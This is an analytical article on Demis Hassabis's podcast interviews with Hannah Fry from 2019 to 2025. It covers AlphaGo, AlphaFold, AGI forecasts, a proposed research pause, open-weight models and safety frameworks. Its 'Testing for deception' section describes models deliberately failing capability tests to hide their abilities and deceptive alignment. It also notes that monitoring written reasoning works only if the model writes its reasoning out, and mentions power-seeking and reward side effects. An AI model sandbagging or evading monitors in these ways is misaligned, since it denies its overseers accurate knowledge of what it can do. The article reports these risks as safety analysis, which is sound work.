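# Demis Hassabis's interviews with Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind: The Podcast, 2019–2025

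## The podcast and the 2019 interview

*Google DeepMind: The Podcast* is a series in which the mathematician Hannah Fry talks to researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It started in August 2019, when the laboratory was still called DeepMind, and had 53 listed episodes by November 2026. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the company, has given Fry four long interviews and one shorter one, all while he was chief executive.

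The first interview came out on 17 September 2019 and closed the first season, as DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) announced. It runs for 37 minutes in the *Google DeepMind* feed. DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022) followed on 15 March 2022 and lasts 30 minutes. Google DeepMind's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024) came out on 14 August 2024 and lasts 50 minutes. The shorter conversation, from the AI for Science Forum, came out on 21 November 2024. It is part of a 54-minute episode, Google DeepMind's *AI for Science with Sir Paul Nurse, Demis Hassabis, Jennifer Doudna* (2024), which also includes a question session with three other Nobel laureates. The most recent interview, also 50 minutes long, came out on 16 December 2025, and the notes in Fry's *Google DeepMind* describe it as the pair's "annual check-in".

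DeepMind pays for the programme, so Hassabis is in effect both interviewee and client. The credits on the series page, Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*, end with "Commissioned by Google DeepMind", and the 2019 credits have the same line with the company's older name. Emma Yousif, the commissioner and producer in the later credits, also co-wrote the company's announcement of the second season, by Fildes, Yousif and colleagues (2022), in *DeepMind*. The company advertises the series with the words "No hype. No spin". Fry asks some awkward questions but seldom presses when Hassabis answers only part of one. She ended the 2019 episode by telling listeners that she normally has little time for "overly optimistic marketing talk", but that after a year of visits to the lab she had decided to share Hassabis's optimism. The interviews are therefore a good record of what Hassabis wanted the public to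 hear, though they are rather poor evidence that he was right.

Fry taught at University College London (UCL) when the series began. On 1 January 2025, she became the first Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics at the University of Cambridge. Hassabis grew up in north London. At 13 he ranked second in the world at chess for his age group, and at 16 he was designing computer games, including *Theme Park*. He studied computer science at Cambridge and earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at UCL, then founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

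Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026, he and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily management of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026) reported the same titles for *Fortune* in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

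### Four terms

DeepMind set out to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Hassabis told Fry in 2019 that the term has no agreed definition. He and Legg used it for a system capable of a wide range of tasks. He described the human-level version as able to do "pretty much" the full spectrum of cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. People usually mean this version when they say AGI, and Hassabis means it when he talks about dates in later interviews.

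Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future, without being shown the correct action. In the standard formulation, the goal is to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

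AlphaGo applied this to Go, a board game with about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many for any computer to check. One neural network proposed promising moves and another estimated who was winning. A search procedure looked ahead only along the lines the networks rated highly. DeepMind trained the system first on games between people and then on games against itself. According to DeepMind's episode guide, it was the first program "to defeat a professional human player" at Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

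AlphaZero, from 2017, no longer learned from human games. DeepMind gave it the rules and let it play itself, and it became stronger than the best earlier programs at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which a transcript site reposted as *Demis Hassabis* (2026), Hassabis later said that these systems share a method. They build a model of the environment and use it to guide the search, so that nobody has to enumerate the possibilities.

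### The brain as evidence

The official transcript of the 2019 interview, DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, has some typing errors, such as "salivation" for "desalination", but it is complete. Much of it is about the brain, which Hassabis called "the only existence proof we have in the universe that intelligence is possible". He thought someone "scrabbling around in the dark" would be crazy to ignore it.

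Hassabis had two uses for neuroscience. The first was as inspiration, because it can suggest new algorithms, architectures and ways of representing information. His doctoral work was an example. He suspected that remembering a past event and imagining a future one draw on the same machinery, a sort of simulation engine. He and his colleagues found that the hippocampus, already known to be critical for memory, is also critical for vivid imagination. In 2019, DeepMind was still trying to build both abilities into its systems.

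The other use was validation. His example was reinforcement learning, which engineers developed before neuroscientists discovered in the 1990s that the brain also implements a form of it. (He presumably meant the finding that dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, a quantity that a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms also computes.) Hassabis argued that if the brain uses a method, the method is worth pushing harder. This can help a research manager decide which failures deserve another year of money and engineers, since new methods nearly always fail at first.

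Hassabis's argument is sound up to a point, but he stretched it. He first said that reinforcement learning could "plausibly" be a component of an AI system, then a few sentences later said that "eventually this must work because the proof of concept is the brain". The brain is evidence that reinforcement learning works in combination with everything else the brain does, but not of how much reinforcement learning contributes, or that an engineer who has that one part can find the rest. The argument seems an acceptable reason to keep funding the method, for imitators and sceptics alike, but it is too strong as a guarantee that the method will work.

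Hassabis wanted AI to imitate the brain's algorithms and overall architecture, an approach he called systems neuroscience. He thought researchers who wanted to copy the brain neuron by neuron were wrong, because silicon and carbon have different strengths and there is no reason for the details of implementation to match.

### Publishing, pace and size

Hassabis described DeepMind as a hybrid, with the focus and pace of a start-up and the long-range questions of a university department. This didn't suit ordinary venture capitalists, who wanted ten times their money back within three to five years, because a research company has barely started after three. So he looked for investors who would wait ten or even twenty years for a thousandfold return, which in 2010 meant self-made billionaires in Silicon Valley. He spent about a year preparing to meet one of them, a former junior chess player.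 When they met at a drinks party, he opened by remarking on how the bishop and the knight, equal in value but very different in their powers, make chess a great game. The investor gave him half an hour the next day to pitch the company.

Fry then asked whether DeepMind was giving away its competitive advantage by publishing its research, which she said other companies don't really do. But Facebook's AI laboratory and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, also published heavily at the time. Hassabis replied that DeepMind had "always published everything we've done". He said that peer review is the gold standard in science and that a field moves faster when its members share ideas. Publishing also gave the company exposure, and some of its papers had collected more than 5,000 citations within two or three years.

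Hassabis expected speed to protect DeepMind from competitors. By the time a paper appears, he said, the laboratory that wrote it should be "one or two ideas even further down the line". This works only while the laboratory is faster than its readers and its next idea is worth more than the published one. Both were easy to believe in 2019, when DeepMind had few rivals of its size and no product that depended on keeping a method secret. Google DeepMind later put limits on what it publishes.

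Later in the same interview he raised a different worry about openness, which he did not dismiss. If DeepMind publishes a great algorithm, people it would never have agreed to help can use it. He said the field would have to consider whether the free exchange of knowledge is acceptable where the applications could be dangerous. So even in 2019 his support for open publication was conditional because of the risk of misuse, though he was not yet worried about competition.

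He also expected DeepMind to "stay relatively small", which he gave as a reason to choose its problems carefully. Soon after, he called it probably the biggest group of its kind anywhere. The two remarks are consistent if the first compares DeepMind with technology companies and the second with AI research groups. His expectation proved wrong when DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023.

### Root node problems

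Fry had heard people all over the building say that DeepMind wanted to use AI to solve everything, and she asked Hassabis what they meant. He said he kept a working list of a dozen to two dozen "root node problems", scientific problems whose solutions would open up many others. The term comes from tree diagrams, in which every branch descends from the root. When Fry asked for the list, he laughed and said he couldn't give it to her, but then named one item, cheap and abundant clean energy.

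He thought cheap, clean energy could come from nuclear fusion, from much better solar panels and batteries, or from superconductors that work at room temperature. One benefit he described was access to fresh water, which many communities, especially poor ones, lack. Desalination plants can already make seawater drinkable, but they use so much energy that only fairly rich countries can rely on them (he mentioned Israel). Cheap, clean energy, he said, would "automatically solve the water access problem" almost straight away.

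Cheap energy would not automatically make desalinated water cheap. The plant, membranes, pipes and staff would still have to be paid for, and for a poor town far from the coast they may be most of the bill. Hassabis partly conceded this a moment later, when he said that the desalination technology might need some improvement too. The example still shows what he meant by a root node, because energy is part of the cost of nearly everything, and a fall in its price helps in many areas even where it does not solve the whole problem.

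Hassabis hoped that DeepMind itself would contribute something in fusion or, more likely, in materials. He said an "AlphaZero like system" might come up with a battery that is 50% more efficient, costs a tenth as much and lasts ten times as long, or a solar material twice as efficient as present ones. He gave these as illustrations, without dates. A battery with a tenth of the price and ten times the life would cost about a hundredth as much per year of service, which would transform the economics of solar power. He probably used "50% more efficient" to mean the energy stored per kilogram, since lithium-ion batteries already return around nine tenths of the energy put into them and that share cannot rise by 50%.

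In 2019, Fry did not raise the harder question of whether a method from board games carries over to chemistry. AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can apply the rules of Go perfectly and determine the winner with certainty, using very little computation. To test a candidate battery material, researchers must either simulate it, which can introduce errors, or make it in a laboratory, which takes time. Hassabis described a version of this requirement years later, when he told Fridman that the approach works if there is a gradient to follow and "you can specify the objective function correctly".

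### No date for AGI

Hassabis gave no date for AGI in this interview, and Fry did not ask for one. She asked how he would know when he was done. He called that a philosophical issue but offered some signposts. A "big watershed moment" would be an AI system making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Other signposts were natural conversation and the ability to learn abstract concepts. He said of these abilities, "We're nowhere near yet."

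Hassabis's first signpost in 2019 was a system that comes up with the discovery itself, with "some kind of true creativity". The Nobel committee honoured him and his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold five years later, but people had chosen that problem and built a tool to solve it.

Two other phrases in the transcript could be read as forecasts. Hassabis described AI as on the way "in the near future", which is too vague to test. He also mentioned "the next decade or two", but as the period in which he expected safety work to be done.

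### Safety, and what keeps him awake

Hassabis separated the technical questions of safety from the problem of bad actors. The technical questions included how to make a system do exactly what its makers want, how to give it values and how to specify its goals. He associated these questions with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and thought they needed much more work. Legg led the DeepMind team that worked on them. In one project, which the company called virtual brain analytics, DeepMind wanted to study activity in artificial neural networks much as neuroscientists use brain scans to see which regions are active while a person does a task. Hassabis hoped for a much better understanding of such networks "in the next few years", and perhaps for mathematical proofs of what it takes to limit a system in a given way.

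Fry asked whether DeepMind, however careful it was, could stop somebody else from "mucking it up for everyone". Hassabis thought the risk could at least be reduced. In his view, the systems of 2019 could play Go but were not yet general enough to be very dangerous, which left time to work out principles. DeepMind had already committed to staying out of military and surveillance uses. He also pointed to biology, where scientists, regulators and the public had spent decades agreeing on rules for work on viruses, embryos and gene editing, and he expected AI to need similar coordination within ten years.

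He also argued that a laboratory has to be near the technical front for others to listen to its views on ethics. He said DeepMind was in the lead "for the moment" and hoped to influence others by example. The argument has some merit, but any laboratory can make it, and if they all do, each has an ethical reason to go faster. Hassabis already treated speed as the defence against competitors, and this argument made it the source of moral authority as well. He did not say what DeepMind would do if safety ever required it to slow down.

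Hassabis said he would be pessimistic about climate change and inequality if AI were not on the way, because solving them takes an exponential improvement in either human behaviour or technology, and he saw little sign of the first. He thought people should try both but put more effort into technology. His doubts about human behaviour are in tension with his hopes for AI safety. If governments cannot act effectively on the climate, it is unclear why they would do so on AI. His best answer was the biological precedents, which mostly concern a profession with far less money at stake.

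In the interview, Hassabis says he can barely sleep because he is "fascinated and also troubled" by how much nobody understands, including the meaning of life, how the universe started and what consciousness is. He compares these questions to a "blaring klaxon" in his mind and sees building AI first as a way to answer them. DeepMind's advertisement for the episode, which promised that Fry would explore "why AI keeps him up at night", could suggest instead that he was worried about AI itself. Hassabis offers no theory of consciousness in the interview and does not say that evolution produced it. He mentions the brain's evolution only once, when he remarks how strange it is that an organ evolved for hunting and gathering can do science.

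## The 2022 interview: AlphaFold, a date for AGI and a pause before it

Fry interviewed Hassabis again in March 2022, for the last episode of the second season. By then DeepMind had solved one of his root node problems with AlphaFold 2, which could predict the shape of a protein. Hassabis told the interviewer Cleo Abram in *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO* that he first came across the problem as an undergraduate at Cambridge, where a biologist friend was obsessed with it.

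A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, often several hundred long. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Structure prediction means working out the shape from the order.

Every two years a contest called CASP tests how well anyone can do this. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters know but haven't made public, so entrants can't look up the answers. To calculate the main score, GDT, assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). GDT is the average of the four percentages, and a score of about 90 is roughly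 as good as an experiment. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest class of proteins.

In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put about 350,000 predicted structures online for anyone to use, including those of nearly all human proteins. A year later, four months after the interview, they raised the number to more than 200 million.

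In 2019, Hassabis had imagined that an "AlphaZero like system" would do this sort of science. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaFold could not learn by playing against itself. It depended on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. Battery researchers have no comparable archive, so AlphaFold is only weak evidence that similar systems will succeed with the other items on his list.

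In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), James Manyika, a senior Google executive, calls AlphaFold the "first proof point" for Hassabis's vision. Protein structure prediction was close to solved, at least for single proteins. Whether it was a root node depends on what other people do with the structures. By July 2022 DeepMind was posting films about biologists using them to tackle plastic pollution and antibiotic resistance. These uses are promising, but a predicted structure is an early step towards a drug or an enzyme, and most of the cost comes later.

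### "In the next decade or two"

This time Fry asked when Hassabis would expect AGI if he were a betting man. He thought it was coming "relatively soon" and said he "wouldn't be super surprised" to see it "in the next decade or two". The quotations come from WilliamKiely's *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk.

A decade or two from the interview is 2032 to 2042. The remark is hard to turn into a probability, since someone can be unsurprised by an event they give one chance in three. Fry later called it his "20-year prediction", and a LessWrong commenter took it to mean that AGI might be less than ten years away. In 2019 Hassabis had used the same phrase, "the next decade or two", for the period in which he expected the safety work to be done. By his 2022 estimate, then, AGI might arrive before that work was finished.

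Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg was more exact. In an episode from February 2022, Legg said he had always thought there was "about a 50-50 chance" of AGI around 2030, and that this still seemed reasonable. Fry said he had been making such predictions for over 20 years. His date is a little before Hassabis's range begins. But Legg then said there was "maybe" some chance of AGI within a decade, and otherwise perhaps within three decades, which sounds less confident than even odds for 2030. By December 2025 his date had moved slightly earlier. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, with full AGI to follow within a decade.

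Hassabis expected progress to be gradual until a system crossed a threshold. Before that there would be a "middle zone" in which AI started to feel "interesting and strange". The signs he would look for were a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that holds up, and a system that comes up with its own problem to solve. The first two resemble the Nobel-worthy discovery he had named in 2019. The third differs because it concerns the system's choice of problem as well as how well it works.

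One commenter objected to the idea of a threshold because people's abilities differ enormously. Someone who is good at mathematics may be unable to write a novel, so there may be no single point at which a machine matches human ability. The commenter also denied that general intelligence exists at all, which seems too strong, but the narrower point matters for Hassabis's plans. If abilities arrive unevenly, a laboratory may be well inside the middle zone in some respects while still seeming far from it in others.

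### Values, sentience and misuse

Fry asked whether anyone could give an AI a moral compass. Hassabis preferred to call it a value system, and thought AI would definitely need one. He reasoned that any goal gives a system an incentive to act in some ways and not others, and that as the system becomes more general, this incentive starts to work like a set of values.

Reinforcement learning makes it easy to see why. A program that maximises its total reward ignores anything the reward leaves out, unless it affects the reward. This hardly matters if the program can only move pieces on a board, but if it can act in the world, its actions can have side effects that the reward doesn't count. In a 2025 conversation with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, Fry gave the example of a system told to minimise her resting heart rate, which could do so by bringing it to zero.

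Hassabis left open what the values should be. If the top goal is to keep humans happy, he asked, which humans, and what does happiness mean? He wanted philosophers, sociologists and psychologists to help define the terms. He also admitted that people find it hard to agree on their collective goals. Better definitions would help clarify what happiness means, but which humans to keep happy is mainly a political question that experts have no special right to settle.

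Others at DeepMind were less worried about choosing the goal. Silver, who had co-written the paper *Reward is Enough*, argued in the same season that almost any reward might produce remarkable intelligence if the environment were complex enough. Raia Hadsell, the company's director of robotics, doubted that one reward could drive a system to learn everything else. Silver replied that it would be fine to have many AIs, each with its own target, such as sailing a boat or winning at chess.

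This alarmed some readers on LessWrong. One pointed out that if nearly any goal leads to intelligence, it may also lead to seeking power, since power helps with nearly any goal. Silver's argument would then be a reason to worry more about which goal the system has. By April 2025 Silver had moved closer to Hassabis. He suggested that a person state a broad wish, such as better health. The system would turn the wish into measurable targets and revise them when people showed distress. He thought this could make AI safer but did not claim to have the answer.

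Hassabis said that none of DeepMind's systems gave him a feeling of "sentience or awareness". They were "just kind of programs that execute, albeit they learn". He could imagine this changing one day. According to a LessWrong commenter, he also said in the episode that it would be best to avoid creating sentient AI at first, because of the ethical issues. If a system can suffer, its owners may wrong it by running it all day as a tool or by deleting it. Deliberately avoiding sentient AI would require some way to tell whether a system is sentient, and Hassabis's feeling when he uses it is a poor test.

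The best outcome Hassabis could imagine was that AGI would help cure diseases such as Alzheimer's and create a new source of renewable energy, leading to what he called "radical abundance". He thought this was "very plausible". When Fry asked what worried him at night, he said one of his biggest worries was what humans would do with AI on the way to AGI. He said it was up to society and governments whether to use AI for good or bad. He did not think society was ready for AGI yet, and hoped the podcast would help prepare it.

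According to DeepMind's announcement, the episode ends with Hassabis's story of a private meeting with the physicist Stephen Hawking about the future of AI. Hawking had told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Hassabis suspected that he had talked Hawking out of his reservations in that one meeting, according to getAbstract's *The Superhero of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a 2016 *Guardian* profile. If he had, Hawking's reservations had returned by October 2016, when he said in Cambridge that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

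### The pause

Hassabis had told Fry that he expected AGI within 20 years and that he thought society was not ready. She then asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". "Potentially," he said, and described how he had always imagined it.

The pause would come when AI reached the "gray zone", his other name for the strange period before AGI. Developers would stop improving their systems' performance and use the time to analyse the systems "down to minute detail", and perhaps to prove things about them mathematically, so that they knew the systems' limits. The world's best scientists would drop what they were doing and help. Hassabis had already raised this with the mathematician Terence Tao, telling him, more or less, that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, was less pressing. He called the idea "Avengers assembled", after the film superheroes who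 join forces, and would later propose something similar as a "CERN for AI".

A proof about a neural network usually shows that for every input x in some set S, the output f(x) stays inside a safe set T. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, so with n units there are up to 2ⁿ patterns to consider, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Researchers can rule out many patterns at once, and they have proved useful statements about small networks, but large language models already had millions of units in 2022. Writing down T is even harder. Nobody has a formula for "does no serious harm", and mathematicians would need one before they could prove that a system satisfies it. The proofs therefore depend on the same questions about values that Hassabis wanted to hand to philosophers. Detailed analysis without proofs seems a more realistic use of the time.

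Commenters on LessWrong mostly liked the aim but doubted the pause would happen. One asked whether Hassabis meant a worldwide pause or only one at DeepMind. He had not specified which, although Fry had asked about DeepMind. A pause by one company would give it time to study its own systems while its competitors kept developing theirs.

He gave a clearer answer a year later, when he refused to sign an open letter. The letter, published in March 2023, called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *williamkiely's shortform* quotes the explanation he gave Sebastian Mallaby for the 2026 biography *The Infinity Machine*. He said a pause by the signatories alone would be no use, because "you need the whole world to pause, including China", and asked who would have monitored it. The letter did call for a verifiable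 pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose one if the companies would not. But his objection stands, because the letter did not explain how anyone would bring China in.

His other reason was weaker. He told Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium during which chips kept improving, so that afterwards a gifted programmer in his parents' garage would have the power of a data centre. But the letter called for a pause of only six months. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years, it grows by about 19% in six months and 32-fold in ten years. Even a 32-fold increase would leave a home computer far short of a data centre with tens of thousands of chips. The argument also applies to his own plan, since a pause long enough to prove the limits of near-human AI would probably last more than six months, and chips would keep improving during it.

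He may have thought 2023 was too early. He saw some hope in there being "only a few leading actors, and we all know each other", which suggests he had in mind an agreement among the top companies. By March 2026 he had informally agreed in principle to stop if every other company did, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

The same LessWrong commenter asked how Hassabis could be sure that his signs would appear early enough before AGI to leave time for the work. Another feared that he was counting on a clear fire alarm. Hassabis gives no good answer to this in the interview. A new theory "that ends up holding" would be a particularly slow warning, because other scientists may need years to confirm it. It would have been safer to tie the pause to something a laboratory can measure during training, such as a score on tests agreed in advance.

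The commenter argued that if the problem is more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, the best minds should start on it at once, and that early work would be useful even if most of them never joined. Some people had started, including Legg's safety team at DeepMind. Hassabis gave a possible reason to wait when he discussed safety charters with Mallaby. He said it is unrealistic to draw bright lines years in advance, because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". That is a fair argument against setting rules early, but it is much less convincing as a reason to delay research, where early mistakes do little harm and people learn from them.

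The last objection was that Google, which had owned DeepMind since 2014, would not let Hassabis stop. A commenter thought he might be relying on a safety committee with control over DeepMind's intellectual property, but suspected that it was a rubber stamp and that Google would ignore it once real money was at stake. The commenter compared it to WhatsApp, whose founders sold it to Facebook with a promise that it would never carry advertising. WhatsApp now has advertising, and the founders have left. After Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, the commenter added that there was no sign of the committee.

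Hassabis came to agree with much of this. He told Mallaby that even a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He had spent years negotiating with Google for a structure that would work without trust, and concluded that the negotiation made trust harder to build. So he chose "leaning into Google rather than leaning out". This included him in discussions when a safety question came up, and shared successes would give his colleagues a reason to listen to him.

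A seat at the table gives Hassabis influence but not the power to stop, which the commenter had asked about. Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially whatever the government wants, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, although Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. In Shapira's *Special Report*, an episode about a coordinated pause, the host complains that it is still unclear whether Hassabis speaks for Google DeepMind on the subject. This kind of trust is also in Hassabis personally, and somebody else has run the laboratory day to day since August 2026.

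## The 2024 interviews: chatbots, Gemini, open models and regulation

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after Hassabis's second interview with Fry, and its popularity alarmed Google. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. The group's main project was Gemini, a family of foundation models (large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks). The first version came out in December 2023.

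DeepMind was famous for games and protein folding, while Google Brain concentrated on language models and features for products such as Google Photos. An introduction to an interview with Hassabis, reposted by Techyes, calls their merger a culture clash meant to get products to market faster. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis put more weight on computing power, saying Google could build bigger models once it stopped having "two or three versions around the company". He also estimated that Google and DeepMind researchers had made about 90% of the breakthroughs underpinning the AI industry. Even if that is right, it was OpenAI that turned the research into a popular chatbot, which is why Google had to reorganise.

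In 2019 Hassabis described DeepMind as a cross between a start-up and a university department. After the merger he called it "the engine room of the whole of Google", in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post.

His third interview with Fry came out on 14 August 2024. Most of the quotations here come from the timestamped notes that Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) posted two days later.

### "Unreasonably effective"

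Hassabis described chatbots as "unreasonably effective". The phrase echoes the physicist Eugene Wigner, who wrote in 1960 about the unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics in describing nature. Hassabis found it "pretty surprising" that language models could infer some things about the real world from text alone, because "they're learning in an abstract domain", according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped*.

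The training objective makes the surprise easier to understand. A language model learns to predict each word, or piece of a word, in a text from those before it. For a text w₁, w₂, …, w_N, training adjusts the model to make −(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) as small as possible. This quantity falls as the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The formula doesn't refer to objects or people, but a model that has picked up the fact that glass breaks will make better predictions about a story in which somebody drops a glass.

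Many researchers had expected this to fail because of the grounding problem. A 1990s AI system might store the sentence "A dog has legs" but have no way to connect the word "legs" with the legs in a picture. The obvious remedy was to give the machine experience through a robot's body or a simulated world, and DeepMind's early work on games fitted that view. In *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis calls this "the first thing I misjudged" and says that language is "more inherently grounded than we thought". This is plausible, since people with bodies wrote the text. People also rate chatbots' answers during later training, which gives the models another indirect link to the world.

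In its description of the episode, Google DeepMind mentions the "unexpected emergence" of conceptual understanding and abstraction. In 2019 Hassabis listed natural conversation and abstract concepts among his signposts for AGI and said AI was nowhere near them. By 2024 chatbots could hold a conversation, and he was arguing about how well they understood it.

### Too much hype and too little

Hassabis thought that people overrated AI in the near term and underrated AGI. Start-ups were claiming abilities their systems lacked, and venture capitalists were chasing what he called "crazy ideas" before the technology was ready. He had complained that spring about hype and grifting in AI. Fortune (2024) reported that some analysts were calling AI a bubble, and compared their arguments to earlier criticisms of cryptocurrency.

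The two halves of his judgement are compatible, since many people who lost money on internet companies in 2000 were still right about the internet. The position also suited him, because the first half applied mostly to start-ups competing for attention and the second half justified Google's spending. He gave no figures for either half, so his accuracy is hard to judge. His most concrete example was that AI did not yet work as a digital assistant.

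### Gemini, Project Astra and agents

Hassabis was modest about Gemini, saying it had "only existed for a year". He liked its trajectory and hoped that Google would be "right at the forefront" when he and Fry next talked. With Gemini 3, Google was at the forefront by their next full-length interview, in December 2025.

Hassabis gave Project Astra as his example of what would come next. Google DeepMind describes it in the podcast's listings as a research prototype for a universal assistant that can understand the world around the user. Google had shown it in May 2024 in a video of a woman walking around an office with her phone's camera on. The assistant answered questions about what was in view and remembered where she had left her glasses.

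Hassabis expected the next generation of systems to be agents, which take actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. He thought Google DeepMind was well placed to build them by "combining AlphaGo with Gemini". On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2024, he had discussed the same idea of putting search and AlphaZero-style training on top of a language model.

AlphaGo's search shows what the combination might involve. At each position s, the search explores the move a with the highest value of

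Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average result the search has found so far after that move, P is the probability that the first neural network gives the move, N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that look promising but that the search has hardly tried. In an agent, Gemini could supply P, because a model trained on text about many trips can suggest sensible steps for booking one. Q is much harder to supply, because it requires an estimate of how well a plan will turn out, and the agent has no rulebook for airlines and hotels from which to simulate the result.

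Mathematics avoids that difficulty because a computer can check a proof. Three weeks before the episode, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaProof, which trained like AlphaZero, but on mathematical problems. A version of Gemini had translated these problems into Lean, a programming language for proofs. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. The result was good evidence for Hassabis's plan in mathematics, but rather weak evidence that it would work for tasks such as arranging a holiday.

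### Open models

In 2019 Hassabis had defended publishing everything, though he already worried about misuse. In 2024 he told Fry that openness is nearly always good and gave as an example Google's publication of the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. He made an exception for dual-use technology, which people can use for harm as well as good, and included AGI in that category. He said good scientists should still have access to such technology, but not bad actors.

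This is difficult with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run (Hassabis usually says "open source"). The owner of a proprietary model can "close the tap off" if somebody misuses it, but Hassabis called releasing an open model a "one-way door". He considered openness safe enough in 2024 but thought it would become dangerous in two to four years, or when systems became more agentic. The two-to-four-year window opened in August 2026. He suggested that laboratories might release open models only if they trail the frontier by about a year, and he expected Google DeepMind to do this with Gemma, its open-weight family.

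Google has roughly kept to it. Gemma 3 appeared in March 2025, and according to Google's technical report, its largest version performed about as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had first shown 13 months earlier. The gap is only six months if measured from the improved Gemini 1.5 Pro of September 2024. Gemma 4 followed in April 2026. But the largest Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single chip, and a model that small would probably trail the frontier under any policy.

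Other companies haven't followed the rule. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched o1 on several reasoning tests. Google's restraint does little to keep an ability from bad actors if they can download it elsewhere.

Delaying the release of an open model doesn't make it harmless. If the best closed model one year can help someone attack a power grid, an equally capable open model can do the same a year later. The delay gives people time to see how criminals misuse the closed version and to repair the systems they attack, so its value depends on whether anyone makes those repairs.

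Google also had commercial reasons to hold models back. Techyes mentions a 2023 memo in which a Google engineer warned that open models were catching up and that the company had no lasting advantage over them. AlphaFold shows how hard it is to separate safety and commercial motives. Before releasing AlphaFold 2, the company consulted more than 30 experts in biosecurity and bioethics, according to Hassabis's (2024) Nobel lecture slides. In May 2024 it published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code, while Isomorphic Labs was using the system to look for drugs. Biologists protested, and the company released the code for non-commercial use that November. Safety may have played some part in the delay, but competition with other drug companies seems enough to explain it.

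### Testing for deception

On the risks of AI, Hassabis placed himself "in the middle", between famous people who see none and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who sees many. He favoured releasing models in stages, first to specialists who try to make the model misbehave, then to a small group of users, then to the public. He said that nobody yet knows how to contain an AGI smarter than its makers, and hoped that better ideas, including AI systems that monitor their successors, would come in time.

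Hassabis would test for deception before any other dangerous ability, because a model that can deceive may also hide its abilities in other tests. For example, a model that detects a test of whether it can break into computers might fail on purpose, so a low score is reassuring only if the model tried. He named agency and self-replication next.

Google DeepMind had published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework three months before the interview. The framework defines levels of dangerous ability and what the company should do when a model reaches one. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The section proposed using an automated monitor to read the model's written reasoning, which works only as long as the model's important reasoning is written out.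 That May, the company's researchers published five tests of whether a model can evade oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, now covers deception through a level for "Stealth and Situational Awareness". But this is a "tracked" level, and the company keeps its "most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies" for threats it classes as critical (Google DeepMind, 2025). That is an odd fit with Hassabis's argument. If deception can invalidate every other test, then once a model reaches the stealth level, its good results at the critical levels should be in doubt. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review of the update, welcomes the tracked levels but finds the new governance section thin, and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little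 outside accountability.

### Waiting to regulate

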